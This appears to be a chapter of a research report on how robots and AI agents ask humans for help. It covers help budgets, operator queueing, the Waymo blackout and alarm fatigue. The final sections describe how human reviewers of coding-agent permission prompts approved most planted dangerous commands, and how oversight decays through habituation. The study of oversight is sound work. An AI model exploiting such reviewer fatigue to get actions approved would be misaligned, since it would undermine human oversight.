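*Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) shows how retuning can go wrong when a monitor keeps learning after deployment. When the threshold was updated after every run, the monitor raised false alarms on only 0.5% of successful runs but flagged only 29% of failing ones. When the threshold was updated only after successful runs, the monitor raised false alarms on 8.2% of successful runs and flagged 94% of failing ones. The first version looks better if judged by false alarms alone, but failing runs presumably entered its record as normal and pushed the threshold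 up.

Updating on successes alone kept false alarms at 8–9% on the main simulated tests, but the rate rose to 19–37% when several changes combined and failures became frequent. This method also requires a person or an automated system to judge whether each run succeeded.

Another option is to let the robot ask for help more often when it predicts the person's actions poorly. *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (Zhao, Simmons and colleagues, 2024) describes ConformalDAgger, a method in which the robot draws an interval around each action it plans. The interval grows when the person's action falls outside it and shrinks a little when the action falls inside. The robot asks for help when the interval is wide. In one test, a person who had taught an arm to wipe along a straight line began to wipe in a zigzag. The arm asked for help more often than it would have with an older method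 and learned the new movement faster. The extra requests are sensible if the person has time to answer them, but otherwise they have to wait.

A team that needs a firm budget can still see the change. The simplest way is to keep applying the old threshold in the background and count the requests it would have triggered. In the lamp example, that count would jump from 10 to 41 on the first day. Random checks, as in ASkDAgger, would also find the missed failures directly. Four random checks a day among the runs without a request would find a troubled run about once every day and a half under the new lamps, compared with about once every four months under the old ones. These checks have to come out of the same budget, so a team may be tempted to cut them.

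### Keeping some requests in reserve

A quantile controls the average help rate, but requests can still bunch together. Some teams set a hard limit instead. In one system that *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026) describes, an AI model watches a simulated household robot, and a second model, GPT-6 Astra, takes over when the robot makes no progress. It may do so at most three times per task, for at most 900 actions each time. This limits the length of the help as well as the number of handovers, so it also caps the burden. (There is little evidence on how well it works. On one task, two runs with this system scored 0.67 on average against 0.17 without it, but in one of the two the second model never acted.)

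A robot with a hard limit on help requests may use them up before it needs them most. If it uses all ten on sponges before lunch, it has none left for a pan of hot oil in the afternoon. Ranking requests by expected saving doesn't fully solve this, because the robot has to decide whether to ask about each sponge without information about later tasks.

Reserving some requests for high-risk states would help. The team might allow seven requests a day for ordinary problems and keep three in reserve. If high-risk states occur once a day on average and independently of one another, three requests will be too few on about one day in 50. That is too often when the hazard is hot oil, so the robot would also need permission to exceed the reserve, or an instruction to stop safely when nobody is available. On most days, two or three reserved requests would go unused when they could have gone to ordinary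 questions. None of these studies tested such an arrangement, but for severe harms it seems clearly better than letting the requests run out.

Deciding what counts as high risk is harder. One option is ThriftyDAgger's learned risk score, but Hoque and colleagues warn that it can be trusted only near the states on which it was trained. In their ring-and-peg task, the trained robot and its helper succeeded in all 20 runs with both the risk and novelty tests, in 18 without the risk test, and in 12 without the novelty test. A reserve that relied on learned risk alone would probably fail in unfamiliar situations. It seems safer to define high risk by the task, using facts that the robot can establish more easily, such as a knife in the gripper or a person within reach.

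The team can then use a more sensitive monitor for those tasks only. Römer and colleagues suggest raising an alarm on either warning sign when a failure could endanger people or damage expensive equipment. This causes many needless stops, which would be unreasonable for tasks with sponges but might be tolerable for the few runs a day that involve hot oil.

Hoque and colleagues also suggest varying the budget over time, with fewer requests at night, when fewer operators are available. But hot oil, for example, is just as dangerous at night, so a team that cuts the night-time budget should also give the robot easier work. Otherwise, the robot will miss failures that it would have caught with a larger budget.

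## What stops and requests cost when a few people serve many robots

A help budget limits how often robots ask for help, but not how long they wait for an answer. When a few operators look after many robots, as companies usually want, a needless request from one robot also delays the others.

### The costs of one alarm

Suppose a warehouse robot stops in an aisle and asks for help. It waits two minutes for an operator, who then needs three minutes to get it moving. The operator has lost three minutes and the robot five. If a forklift was stuck behind it, the driver has lost up to five minutes as well. With a waiting time w and a handling time h,

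cost of a request = h × operator's cost per minute + (w + h) × (value of the robot's output per minute + harm to others per minute)

The harm to others is usually zero but occasionally very large, for example when an ambulance is behind the robot. The monitor's threshold has little effect on h, but it can change w for the whole fleet.

### Four operators and a hundred robots

Call centres estimate waiting times with the Erlang C formula. *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* (Goodall, 2024) applies it to remote support for driverless cars. The standard version assumes that requests arrive randomly and independently and join a single line. It also assumes that handling times follow an exponential distribution, so most are short and a few are long.

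Let λ be the number of requests per hour, μ the number one operator can handle per hour, and c the number of operators. The load A = λ/μ is the average number of operators at work. The probability that a request has to wait is

P(wait) = X / (1 + A + A²/2! + … + Aᶜ⁻¹/(c − 1)! + X), where X = (Aᶜ/c!) × c/(c − A)

and the mean wait, counting requests that get an immediate answer as zero, is

mean wait = P(wait) / (cμ − λ)

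If four operators serve 100 robots and a request takes three minutes on average, each operator can handle 20 requests an hour. If each robot asks for help once every two hours, λ is 50 requests an hour and A is 50/20, or 2.5. The formula gives a 32% chance that a request has to wait. Dividing 0.32 by the spare capacity of 30 requests an hour gives a mean wait of 38 seconds.

| Requests per robot-hour | Operators' time in use | Requests that wait | Mean wait | Robots stopped at any moment |
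|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 63% | 32% | 38 seconds | 3 |
| 0.6 | 75% | 51% | 1.5 minutes | 5 |
| 0.7 | 88% | 74% | 4.4 minutes | 9 |
| 0.75 | 94% | 87% | 10 minutes | 17 |
| 0.8 | 100% | – | no steady state | – |

Between the first row and the third, requests rise by 40% and the mean wait becomes seven times as long. At 0.8, requests arrive exactly as fast as four operators can handle them. Any random cluster of requests then creates a backlog that the operators have no spare time to clear, and in the model the backlog grows without limit.

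A real line of robots can't do that, because a stopped robot doesn't send new requests. But if each working robot sends two requests an hour, operators who answer 80 an hour can keep only 40 robots working, and the other 60 stand still.

The cost rule for thresholds assumed that a needless question always causes the same delay, but when a few people serve many robots, the delay depends on how busy those people are. When each robot makes 0.5 requests per hour, one extra request per hour adds about 3.4 minutes of waiting across the fleet. At 0.7 requests per robot-hour, it adds about 46 minutes, nearly all of it to other robots. A question that would save 20 minutes of robot time is therefore worth asking at the lower rate but not at the higher one.

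A fifth operator would cut the mean wait at 0.7 from 4.4 minutes to 45 seconds. Sharing operators across sites helps even more. With 2,500 robots and 100 operators, the same ratio, the mean wait at 0.7 is about two seconds, because a random cluster of requests is small compared with the size of the team. A big support centre can therefore run at high load with hardly any waiting, as long as the requests are independent.

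### Requests that arrive together

Robots in one building share lighting and a network, and cars in one city share weather, so when something goes wrong, many of them may request help at once. Daw, Hampshire and Pender (2020), in *Beyond Safety Drivers*, analysed queues in which requests arrive in batches. Their main example is a driverless car that, when its uncertainty is high, simulates several possible futures and sends each one to a different operator. They note that dense groups of cars and bursts of requests also produce batches.

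Requests wait much longer when they arrive in batches, even if the hourly average stays the same. Suppose the 100 robots still send 50 requests an hour, but in five groups of ten that arrive at random times. The mean wait rises from 38 seconds to 8.4 minutes. (This follows from Daw and colleagues' balance equations with a batch size of ten.) The operators are still busy 63% of the time, so a manager who tracks only that figure would miss the change.

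Daw and colleagues also distinguish two targets that are the same when requests arrive one at a time. One is the chance that all operators are busy when a batch arrives, so no request in it gets immediate help. The other is the chance that at least one request in the batch has to wait. In the example, the first is 56% and the second is 100%, since four operators can never take ten requests at once. A company that promises immediate answers should state which target it means.

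In the worst case, every robot requests help at once. Four operators would then need about 72 minutes to reach the last of 100 robots, and the average robot would wait 35 minutes. The times are practically the same for 100 operators and 2,500 robots, so the large centre loses its advantage in this case.

Goodall also compares routine and emergency demand for the whole US. If all driving were automated, each car needed help once every 397 hours and each case took five minutes, 19,072 remote operators working in shifts would be enough. But about 147,000 vehicles are on the road in Boston at any given moment. If an emergency left them all needing a remote driver, there would be nearly eight cars for every operator in the country, including those off duty.

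Waymo's test cars in California averaged 397 hours between disengagements in 2018. A disengagement means that the software gave up control or a test driver took over. The figure is old, and it doesn't measure how often a driverless car asks remote staff a question. A newer rate would change the number of operators, but the contrast would remain unless there were nearly as many operators as cars.

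### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo said it had introduced its confirmation checks at dark traffic signals out of caution during its early deployment. The checks had worked in smaller outages, but this time the cars sent requests faster than staff could answer them.

Waymo (2026) described the power outage in a January filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services. Some traffic signals failed as early as noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 pm, confirmation requests rose far above their usual volume and answers slowed. The cars are designed to wait for an answer, so some stood still at dark intersections. At about 5:55 pm, Waymo suspended the service and began to park its cars or call them back. It resumed service the next day,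 except where the power was still out.

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars entered or were already in the blackout area. They made 1,593 stops that lasted at least two minutes and counted as needing outside help. After more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself, and after the rest, people had to retrieve it. Waymo stressed that not all of the stops happened at dark signals, because congestion or other drivers caused some of them. SFCTA (2026), the county's transportation authority, wrote of more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that figure counts stops, and the cars in the area averaged about two each.

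According to SFCTA, Waymo's cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout. City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and once spent 53 minutes on hold, as The Voice of San Francisco reported from a hearing in March 2026. Waymo told the city that the surge in cars asking for confirmation had also slowed its answers on the hotline, which could have helped clear blocked streets.

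Axios reported that outside experts at first suspected the blackout had disabled mobile networks and cut the cars off from remote staff. Waymo's later account suggests that the backlog was the cause. Philip Koopman, a self-driving car safety expert, told Fortune that it looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software fault. He thought Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars began having trouble. That would have reduced the number of new requests, which is the quickest remedy when operators can't keep up. Waymo's staff told the March hearing that they had wanted passengers to reach their destinations, and that the power company's estimates of when power would return had been too optimistic.

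Missy Cummings, who heads a robotics centre at George Mason University, rejected the idea that a blackout in California is a rare event nobody could plan for. Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) reports that she called for regulation of how companies use remote operation.

The law scholar Bryant Walker Smith raised a different possibility in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, that poor sorting and assignment of requests can make delays grow well beyond what a shortage of staff would cause. This fits the figures reasonably well. A car that waits at an intersection holds up the cars behind it, including other robotaxis, and some of those may then ask for help too. The standard queueing model leaves out this feedback because it assumes that waiting robots do not create new requests. Waymo has not published hourly request counts,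 which would show how strong the feedback was.

### One answer for the whole fleet

Waymo has since added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dead traffic signals, so staff can respond sooner. Staff can now also mark a region as blacked out, and cars that come to a dead signal there "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance", Waymo's Chinmay Jain said (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*).

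When many robots ask the same question, answering it once is far more efficient than hiring enough people to answer each robot separately. In the example with four operators, answering a hundred identical requests one by one takes 300 minutes of work, while sending one answer to the whole fleet takes three minutes.

There is a good case for dropping the check. A single dark signal is unusual and might mean that the camera has missed something. During a blackout, a car should expect dark signals, so asking about them adds little. However, a large blackout also changes the streets in other ways. Traffic was so bad in December that police officers directed it by hand at some intersections, and a car that skips the check has to recognise and obey them by itself. A mistake in a fleet-wide instruction would also affect every car in the region at once.

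The most useful evidence would be the share of checks in which remote staff told a waiting car to do something other than what it was about to do, but Waymo has not published it. If they almost never did, most of the checks were false alarms and Waymo gave up very little. Waymo noted in its filing that nobody can be certain whether help was necessary at every such stop without an expert review of each one.

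The new rule also covers only dead traffic signals. In July 2026, San Francisco's mayor asked the state for new standards covering major events and emergencies, after gridlock involving Waymo cars on the Fourth of July (ABC7 San Francisco, *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown*, 2026). In November, Waymo paused its San Francisco service during a storm because several cars had got stuck on flooded streets and caused traffic jams (Campbell, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, 2026). Engineers can write a rule for each shared cause after it has happened once, but the next one may be different. If the company stopped sending out more robots whenever a set number were already waiting, that limit would work whatever the cause.

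### Which robot gets the next free operator?

First come, first served is simple, but a robot blocking a fire engine should not have to wait behind one that is unsure about a parcel. Hoque, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Fleet-DAgger*, studied how to assign a small team of people to a large fleet that learns from their corrections. They measure the result as a return on human effort:

return = (number of people / number of robots) × completed tasks / (1 + time people spent helping)

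If a fleet completes the same number of tasks with half the help, its return on that help roughly doubles. Leaving people idle can raise the return, so the method gives no help to a robot whose priority score is zero, even when someone is free.

At each step, the software scores every robot and sends available helpers to those with the highest scores. Each helper stays for a minimum time, which prevents the rapid back-and-forth that made SafeDAgger a burden for one person. The version that Hoque and colleagues recommend gives priority to robots that have failed and need a reset, then to robots whose policy is uncertain, and then to those at risk of a failure that would need a reset. During an early training period, failed robots get no help, because correcting a robot that is still running teaches the shared policy more than resetting one that has failed.

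The researchers compared the recommended rule with alternatives using 100 simulated robots and ten simulated helpers on three tasks: a humanoid walking, a four-legged robot walking, and a robot hand turning a cube. The rule led to more completions on all three, and its return on human effort was up to 8.8 times as high. Its advantage was smaller on the cube task, where it also needed more resets. The robots could not do this task unaided, so resetting them quickly mostly gave them more chances to drop the cube.

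In a physical test, four arms pushed blocks with help from two people. The rule again came out ahead, but only slightly. The researchers suspect that the uncertainty score works less well with real people than with simulated helpers. Two people may push a block from different sides with equal success, and a policy trained on both looks uncertain even though it needs no help.

The simulations also leave out much of what makes support centres slow, because their helpers switch between robots instantly and understand each situation perfectly. In practice, a helper can get a situation wrong. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that a Waymo car illegally passed a stopped school bus after relying on wrong information from a remote assistant, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. Hoque and colleagues also assume that robots don't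 affect one another. In a traffic jam, the car at the front may need help most, even if it is less uncertain than the cars behind it. A priority rule for robots in public places should therefore account for what each stopped robot is blocking, which the return on human effort leaves out.

### When waiting is not an option

A car merging onto a motorway can't stop and join a queue. Hickert, Li and Wu (2021), in *Cooperation for Scalable Supervision of Autonomy in Mixed Traffic*, therefore modelled remote supervisors without a waiting line. A supervisor takes over a merging car whenever it and a car already on the motorway could both reach the merge point within the next few seconds. If all k supervisors are busy, the car merges unsupervised. With load A, the share of cars that this happens to is

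P(unsupervised) = (Aᵏ/k!) / (1 + A + A²/2! + … + Aᵏ/k!)

Four supervisors with a load of 2.5, as in the first row of the queueing table, would miss 15% of the merges that need them. Missing fewer than one in a thousand would take nine supervisors, who would be idle about 72% of the time. The same amount of work therefore takes more than twice the staff when requests can't wait.

Hickert and colleagues found that cooperation between cars can reduce the load on supervisors much more than hiring more of them can. To merge safely, a car has to allow for another car accelerating as hard as it can. At 30 metres per second, a car that can accelerate by 1 metre per second squared could be anywhere in the next 198 metres within six seconds. If the other car broadcasts its planned path, the merging car only has to avoid that car's length plus a safety margin. If the other car also makes room, the merge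 may not trigger supervision at all. In the model, this cooperation improves the reliability of supervision by orders of magnitude. The number of supervisors needed per automated car falls as more cars on the road are automated.

These results come from calculations for a single-lane ring road with cars spread evenly along it, so the exact gains may not carry over to a busy motorway. The calculations also assume that merges trigger supervision independently. Heavy rain or a broken-down lorry would violate that assumption, much as the blackout did. The general approach still seems right, because a request that the robots prevent needs no operator even when that assumption fails. Warehouse robots that share their routes could avoid many of the standoffs in narrow aisles that would otherwise need a person.

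### What companies publish

Waymo has disclosed more about its staffing than most companies. In February 2026, about 70 remote assistance agents were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one agent for about 43 cars, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). The fleet was providing more than 400,000 rides a week. Seventy people on duty around the clock work 11,760 hours a week, so agents could spend at most about 1.8 minutes on each ride on average. Some of those agents belong to a team that handles collisions and works with emergency services, which leaves even less time for ordinary questions.

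Averages like these are of little use for understanding a blackout. SFCTA reported that at the March hearing, Waymo's representatives declined to give the ratio of remote operators to operating cars, or to say when the company would increase its capacity. At a conference with the state regulator in January, Waymo had also called the number of stops a trade secret, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). It published the number three weeks later but reserved the right to keep such data confidential in future.

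In the Senate inquiry, Senator Markey's staff asked seven US companies (Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox) how often remote staff assist their vehicles, and all of them refused to answer. Several did disclose their network delay. Waymo's is typically 150 milliseconds one way for staff in the US and 250 milliseconds for staff abroad. Such delays matter if a person steers remotely, as Tesla's staff can at up to 10 miles per hour. For a car that waits for advice, the time until a person picks up the request matters far more. Waymo said in its filing only that staff usually respond promptly.

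Under rules that California tightened in April 2026, companies must answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds and direct their cars out of an emergency zone within two minutes of an official message, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The 30-second limit doesn't cover help requests from cars, so a company could meet it by reserving staff for the hotline while its cars wait longer.

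The state also replaced disengagement reports, the kind of data behind Goodall's estimate, with reports on immobilised vehicles. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) defines an immobilised vehicle as a driverless car that has stopped in an active traffic lane, can't continue, and has to be retrieved or driven by a person. A car that blocks a lane for ten minutes, then drives off by itself once a remote worker tells it to go, apparently doesn't count. By that definition, more than 96% of Waymo's 1,593 long stops in the blackout would go unreported.

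There seem to be no comparable public figures on staffing, help rates or response times for robots in warehouses, shops or homes, although Amazon, Nimble and Plus One have used remote helpers for warehouse robots, as Hoque and colleagues note. A customer considering such a service could ask for the number of requests per robot-hour and the average handling time, which are enough for the queueing calculation above. The largest number of requests ever received within ten minutes would better indicate how long the robots might stand still on a bad day.

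## How operators respond when most alarms are false

The queueing formulas assume that an operator picks up every request, spends the usual time on it and gives a sound answer. But an operator who has just found nothing wrong ten times in a row might answer the eleventh request late, approve whatever the robot proposes, or ignore the request. Researchers have looked for this effect in students, nurses and air traffic controllers, and have not always found it.

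### Acting on alarms and trusting silence

Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler's *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning* distinguishes compliance with a warning system, the tendency to act when an alarm sounds, from reliance on it, the tendency to hold off while no alarm sounds. An operator complies by opening the camera feed as soon as a robot calls, and relies on the robot's monitor by getting on with other work while the robot is quiet.

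In principle, compliance should depend on alarm precision, and reliance on how often runs without an alarm go wrong. False alarms should therefore mainly reduce compliance, and misses reliance. But operators see far more false alarms than misses. The earlier example monitor, whose alarms are right 9% of the time, gives false alarms every day, while only about 1 in 3,800 of its silent runs goes wrong. If it missed half of all bad runs instead of one in twenty, that rate would rise to only 1 in 380, and an operator could work for weeks without noticing the difference.

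Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested whether the two kinds of damage stay separate. In each of 80 half-minute trials, 32 students used a joystick to keep a drifting target in place while watching a deliberately hard-to-read gauge. They had to press a key if the gauge showed a failure, meaning a value outside the permitted range, which happened in half of the trials. One group had no alarm, and another had a voice alarm that made no errors. A third group's alarm caught all 40 failures but also sounded in 32 of the 40 trials without one. The last group's alarm gave no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40 failures. The students knew in advance which kind of error to expect.

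| | No alarm | Perfect | False-alarm-prone | Miss-prone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response time, all failures | 0.82 s | 0.42 s | 1.91 s | 0.88 s |
| Response time, failures with an alarm | – | 0.41 s | 1.69 s | 0.37 s |
| Accuracy (d′, higher is better) | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |

With the false-alarm-prone system, students took four times as long to respond to a real alarm as with the perfect one, and they did worse than students who had no alarm. Misses did not reduce compliance, as students responded to the miss-prone system's alarms as fast as to the perfect system's.

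Surprisingly, false alarms also damaged students' reliance on the system while it was silent. The false-alarm-prone system never missed a failure, so students could safely have ignored the gauge until an alarm sounded. But even before any alarm had sounded, they steered significantly worse in the joystick task than the group with the perfect alarm, presumably because they kept glancing at the gauge.

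Dixon and colleagues suggest that people notice false alarms more easily than misses and come to see the whole system as unreliable. They also suggest that students looked at the gauge early to be ready for the next alarm. That seems quite likely in this experiment, because an alarm came in nine trials out of ten. An operator whose robot calls in one run out of twenty has much less reason to check early.

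An earlier experiment with simulated drones provides similar evidence. In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues tracked people's eyes while they flew a mission and searched the ground, with an alarm monitoring the drone's systems. The researchers reported that frequent false alarms led people to look more at the system gauges and less at the rest of the job, although the experiment was too small to be conclusive.

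### Answering as often as alarms prove true

If people can't easily check an alarm, they may decide whether to respond based on how often past alarms were true. In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave 138 students a demanding task and interrupted it with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the chance that an alarm was true, a behaviour called probability matching. When a quarter of the alarms were true, for example, they answered roughly one in four. The other 10% answered either all alarms or none.

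Matching is a poor strategy for anyone who can't tell true alarms from false ones. If a quarter of alarms are true and someone answers a random quarter, they handle 62.5% of alarms correctly (0.25² + 0.75²). Ignoring every alarm would give 75%. If a miss is serious enough, the best policy under the cost rule for thresholds is to answer every alarm. Answering some at random is never better than the better of these two policies.

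For a robot fleet, the effect could be drastic:

share of troubled runs rescued = share the monitor detects × share of alarms the operator answers

The example monitor raised 545 alarms in 10,000 runs, 48 of them justified. An operator who matched their response rate to the share of justified alarms would answer 9% of them and reach about 4 of the 50 bad runs. If a higher threshold meant that the monitor detected only 80% of bad runs but interrupted only 1% of good ones, it would raise about 140 alarms, 29% of them justified. A matching operator would then reach 11 or 12 bad runs, almost three times as many. These numbers are only an illustration, because they stretch a finding from students and a precision of 25% a long way, to paid operators and 9%. Still, a team can't work out the best threshold from the monitor's error rates alone, because it also depends on how operators respond to alarms.

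Matching may be fairly easy to correct. *Probability matching in choice under uncertainty* (2016) describes people who kept matching when money was at stake, even with no pattern to exploit. Many of them rated the better strategy as superior once someone described it to them. Telling operators that one call in eleven is real, and that this makes every call worth answering, might therefore help, though choosing between bets is very different from working a night shift.

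People also stop matching their response rate to the alarm's reliability when they can check the alarms themselves. The students in Dixon's study could read the gauge, and they agreed with 93% of the true alarms but only 35% of the false ones. Telling the two apart took them extra time.

### Alarms on hospital wards

Hospitals have the most alarms and the most research on them. Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded every monitor alarm in five intensive care units in San Francisco for 31 days. The monitors produced 2,558,760 alarms for 461 patients. Most were silent text messages, but 381,560 were audible, or 187 per bed per day, so a nurse with two patients would hear one about every four minutes. Nurse scientists reviewed 12,671 alarms that signaled abnormal heart rhythms and judged 88.8% false. Even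 among 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a fast and potentially dangerous rhythm, 93% were for episodes too short to need treatment.

Those counts cover what nurses hear but not how they respond. *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time* examines their responses using 210 hours of video of 36 nurses at a children's hospital. Of the alarms for patients' conditions, 12.9% in intensive care and 1.0% on the general ward required action. The researchers measured how long nurses took to enter the room, or look in, after a potentially critical alarm that sounded while no clinician was there. The table gives the minutes until they had responded to half and to three quarters of these alarms.

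| Needless alarms from the same patient in the past two hours | Intensive care: half | Intensive care: three quarters | Ward: half | Ward: three quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 1.6 | 8.0 | 9.8 | 17.8 |
| 30–79 | 6.3 | 17.8 | 11.6 | 22.4 |
| 80 or more | 16.0 | 28.4 | 8.3 | 57.6 |

In intensive care, fast and slow responses alike became slower. On the ward, the typical response time hardly changed, but the slow responses became far slower. A manager who looked only at the ward median would have concluded that staff responded fastest to the patients with the most alarms.

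Alarm fatigue would explain this pattern, but so would a heavy workload. A patient who sets off 80 alarms in two hours may be one of several who need attention, and the sample was too small to adjust for that. Nurses may also have judged correctly that most of these alarms could wait. In a later study at a children's hospital, 50 of 11,745 alarms required action, according to *Study: These factors impact nurse response time to bedside monitor alarms* in Becker's Hospital Review.

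Swedish emergency departments show a much weaker effect. Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, analysed 396,011 alarms from three of them. Staff confirmed high-severity alarms after a median of 11 seconds and low-severity ones after 132 seconds. It took 128 extra alarms per hour to slow the high-severity confirmations by one second. For low-severity alarms, about five extra per hour had the same effect. Staff seem to have protected the urgent alarms and let the others slide, which is what one would want. (Confirming an alarm can be as little as pressing a button, so these times are not comparable with a walk to the patient's room.)

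*Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* notes that researchers have no agreed measure of alarm fatigue and lack evidence on how strongly it depends on the number of alarms. That seems a fair description of the hospital literature. Hospitals clearly have a great many needless alarms, but how these affect behaviour is much less certain.

### Air traffic controllers who didn't cry wolf

The clearest evidence against a "cry wolf" effect comes from air traffic control, where software warns controllers when two aircraft are on course to pass too close to each other. *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined the radar tracks surrounding 495 alerts. It found that 45% were false, with rates at individual centres ranging from 28% to 58%. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but there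 was no evidence that these unanswered alerts were true. They also did not respond more slowly. Controllers had often changed an aircraft's course before the alert came.

About 55% of the controllers' alerts were true, as were 56% of the alarms that slowed Dixon's students, so precision alone can't explain why the controllers coped and the students didn't. The controllers' main advantage was probably that they were already watching the traffic. They often knew whether an alert was real, and could check by glancing at the screen in front of them. The students had to work out a value from a badly designed gauge. Checking was hardest for the nurses, whose phones showed only a room number and the word "monitor". They had to walk to the room or look through a window to find out what was wrong.

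The air traffic result also has limits. It covers fewer than 300 true alerts, so it could easily have missed a small number of dangerous non-responses. It also compares only centres with moderate false-alert rates. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) reports that 313 of 315 conflict alerts from a West African system over 11 months were false. The American data don't cover rates that high, so they can't show that controllers there would take the next alert seriously, and it would be surprising if they did.

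### Alarm limits in process plants

Refineries and power stations try to limit the number of alarms. The best-known guideline is EEMUA 191, first published by the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association in 1999 and now in its fourth edition as *Alarm Systems* (2024). The automation company ABB lists its main benchmarks as fewer than one alarm per ten minutes in steady operation and fewer than ten in the first ten minutes after a major upset. The Energy Institute's *Alarm handling* (2011) compared the recommended 144 alarms a day with actual averages of 1,200 in oil and gas, 1,500 in petrochemicals and 2,000 in power generation.

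These targets rest largely on the practical experience of the companies on the committees that wrote them, rather than on measured limits of human attention. Emerson's *Alarm management by numbers* makes this point about EEMUA 191 and two industry standards, ISA-18.2 and IEC 62682, which set 12 alarms an hour as the most an operator can manage over the long term.

Simulator experiments support a limit on the alarm rate operators can handle, but their results differ on where it lies. *Empirically evaluating and developing alarm rate standards* (Uhack, 2010) found a severe drop in alarm handling between 10 and 20 alarms per ten minutes. *Performance of control room operators in alarm management* (Buddaraju, 2011), which tested 25 professional pipeline and refinery operators, found a significant change in response time only between 25 and 30. Chemical Processing's *How Many Alarms Can an Operator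 Handle?* reports that professionals took 19 seconds per alarm at the lowest rate and almost 26 at the highest. At 30 alarms per ten minutes, that is almost 13 minutes of work arriving every ten minutes, so unhandled alarms must build up.

A robot company shouldn't copy these limits without considering handling time. Twelve alarms an hour take up four minutes at 20 seconds each, while twelve help requests take up 36 minutes at three minutes each. In the example with four operators and 100 robots, each operator got 12.5 requests an hour even in the quietest row of the table, which exceeds the plants' maximum. The limits also don't account for precision. An alarm system that sends an operator one alarm every ten minutes is useless if all of them are false, even though the rate is low.

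### Approving prompts from software agents

Software agents that write code and run commands on a person's computer often ask for permission first. Their makers log the answers, and these logs are some of the largest samples of people supervising autonomous systems. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, accepted 93% of permission prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

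Neither percentage shows that people had stopped paying attention. If 97% of the commands are harmless, a perfectly careful user approves 97% of them. Measuring attention requires knowing which commands are dangerous, so Anthropic planted dangerous commands in an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through a coding session, each tester saw a prompt with one clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if approved. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

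The testers' 86% approval of obviously dangerous commands is a remarkably poor result for human review. Reviewers would probably do somewhat better in real work, because the testers had no project of their own to lose. The decline over a session could also partly reflect who reached the later prompts, since people who click quickly get to the fiftieth prompt sooner. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing the prompts with its automated check. Even so, these caveats come nowhere near accounting for such a high approval rate.

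Habituation also seems to build up over months. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects. Between the first and last tenth of each person's reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, while the number of comments on specific lines fell by 22%. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same period, so the reviewers hadn't become more lenient in general. However, the agents received updates during those months, and the study didn't directly measure the quality of their code, so some of the extra approvals may have been deserved.

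The content of prompts matters as well as their number. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and users' files, and uninformative prompts played a part in 31. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine and doesn't show what the script will do. In another 80 reports, people had approved actions automatically, which is closer to switching the protection off. By contrast, Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval. Plans may be wrong more often than commands, but they are also written for people to read and cover things people have opinions on.

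### Which of these operators resembles a robot's?

A robot that asks for help and waits has more in common with a permission prompt than with a hospital alarm. A nurse can ignore an alarm and nothing happens, at least for a while, but a robot whose request is ignored stands in the aisle until someone complains. Operators are therefore under pressure to answer quickly, and the easiest quick answer is to approve whatever the robot proposes. A company that measures only response times might see them improve while its operators stop reading the questions. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, similarly warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or the need to keep moving rather than growing trust.

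This matters most for methods such as KnowNo, whose guarantee assumes that the person always picks the right option. If operators caught bad options only as often as Anthropic's testers caught dangerous commands, the promised success rate would not hold. Operators would probably do better, since choosing between two bowls takes at least some thought, unlike simply saying yes. They would lose that advantage if the robot displayed the option it ranked highest with a large "confirm" button.

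The air traffic study suggests that context protects people from the effects of false alarms, and remote operators usually lack it. A controller has followed the same aircraft for minutes, while an operator with 40 robots first sees a robot when it calls, so a few seconds of video from before the stop could help a lot. The operator also has little chance to take extra glances, as Dixon's students did with the gauge. They have to assume that a robot that hasn't called is fine, whether or not they trust its silence.

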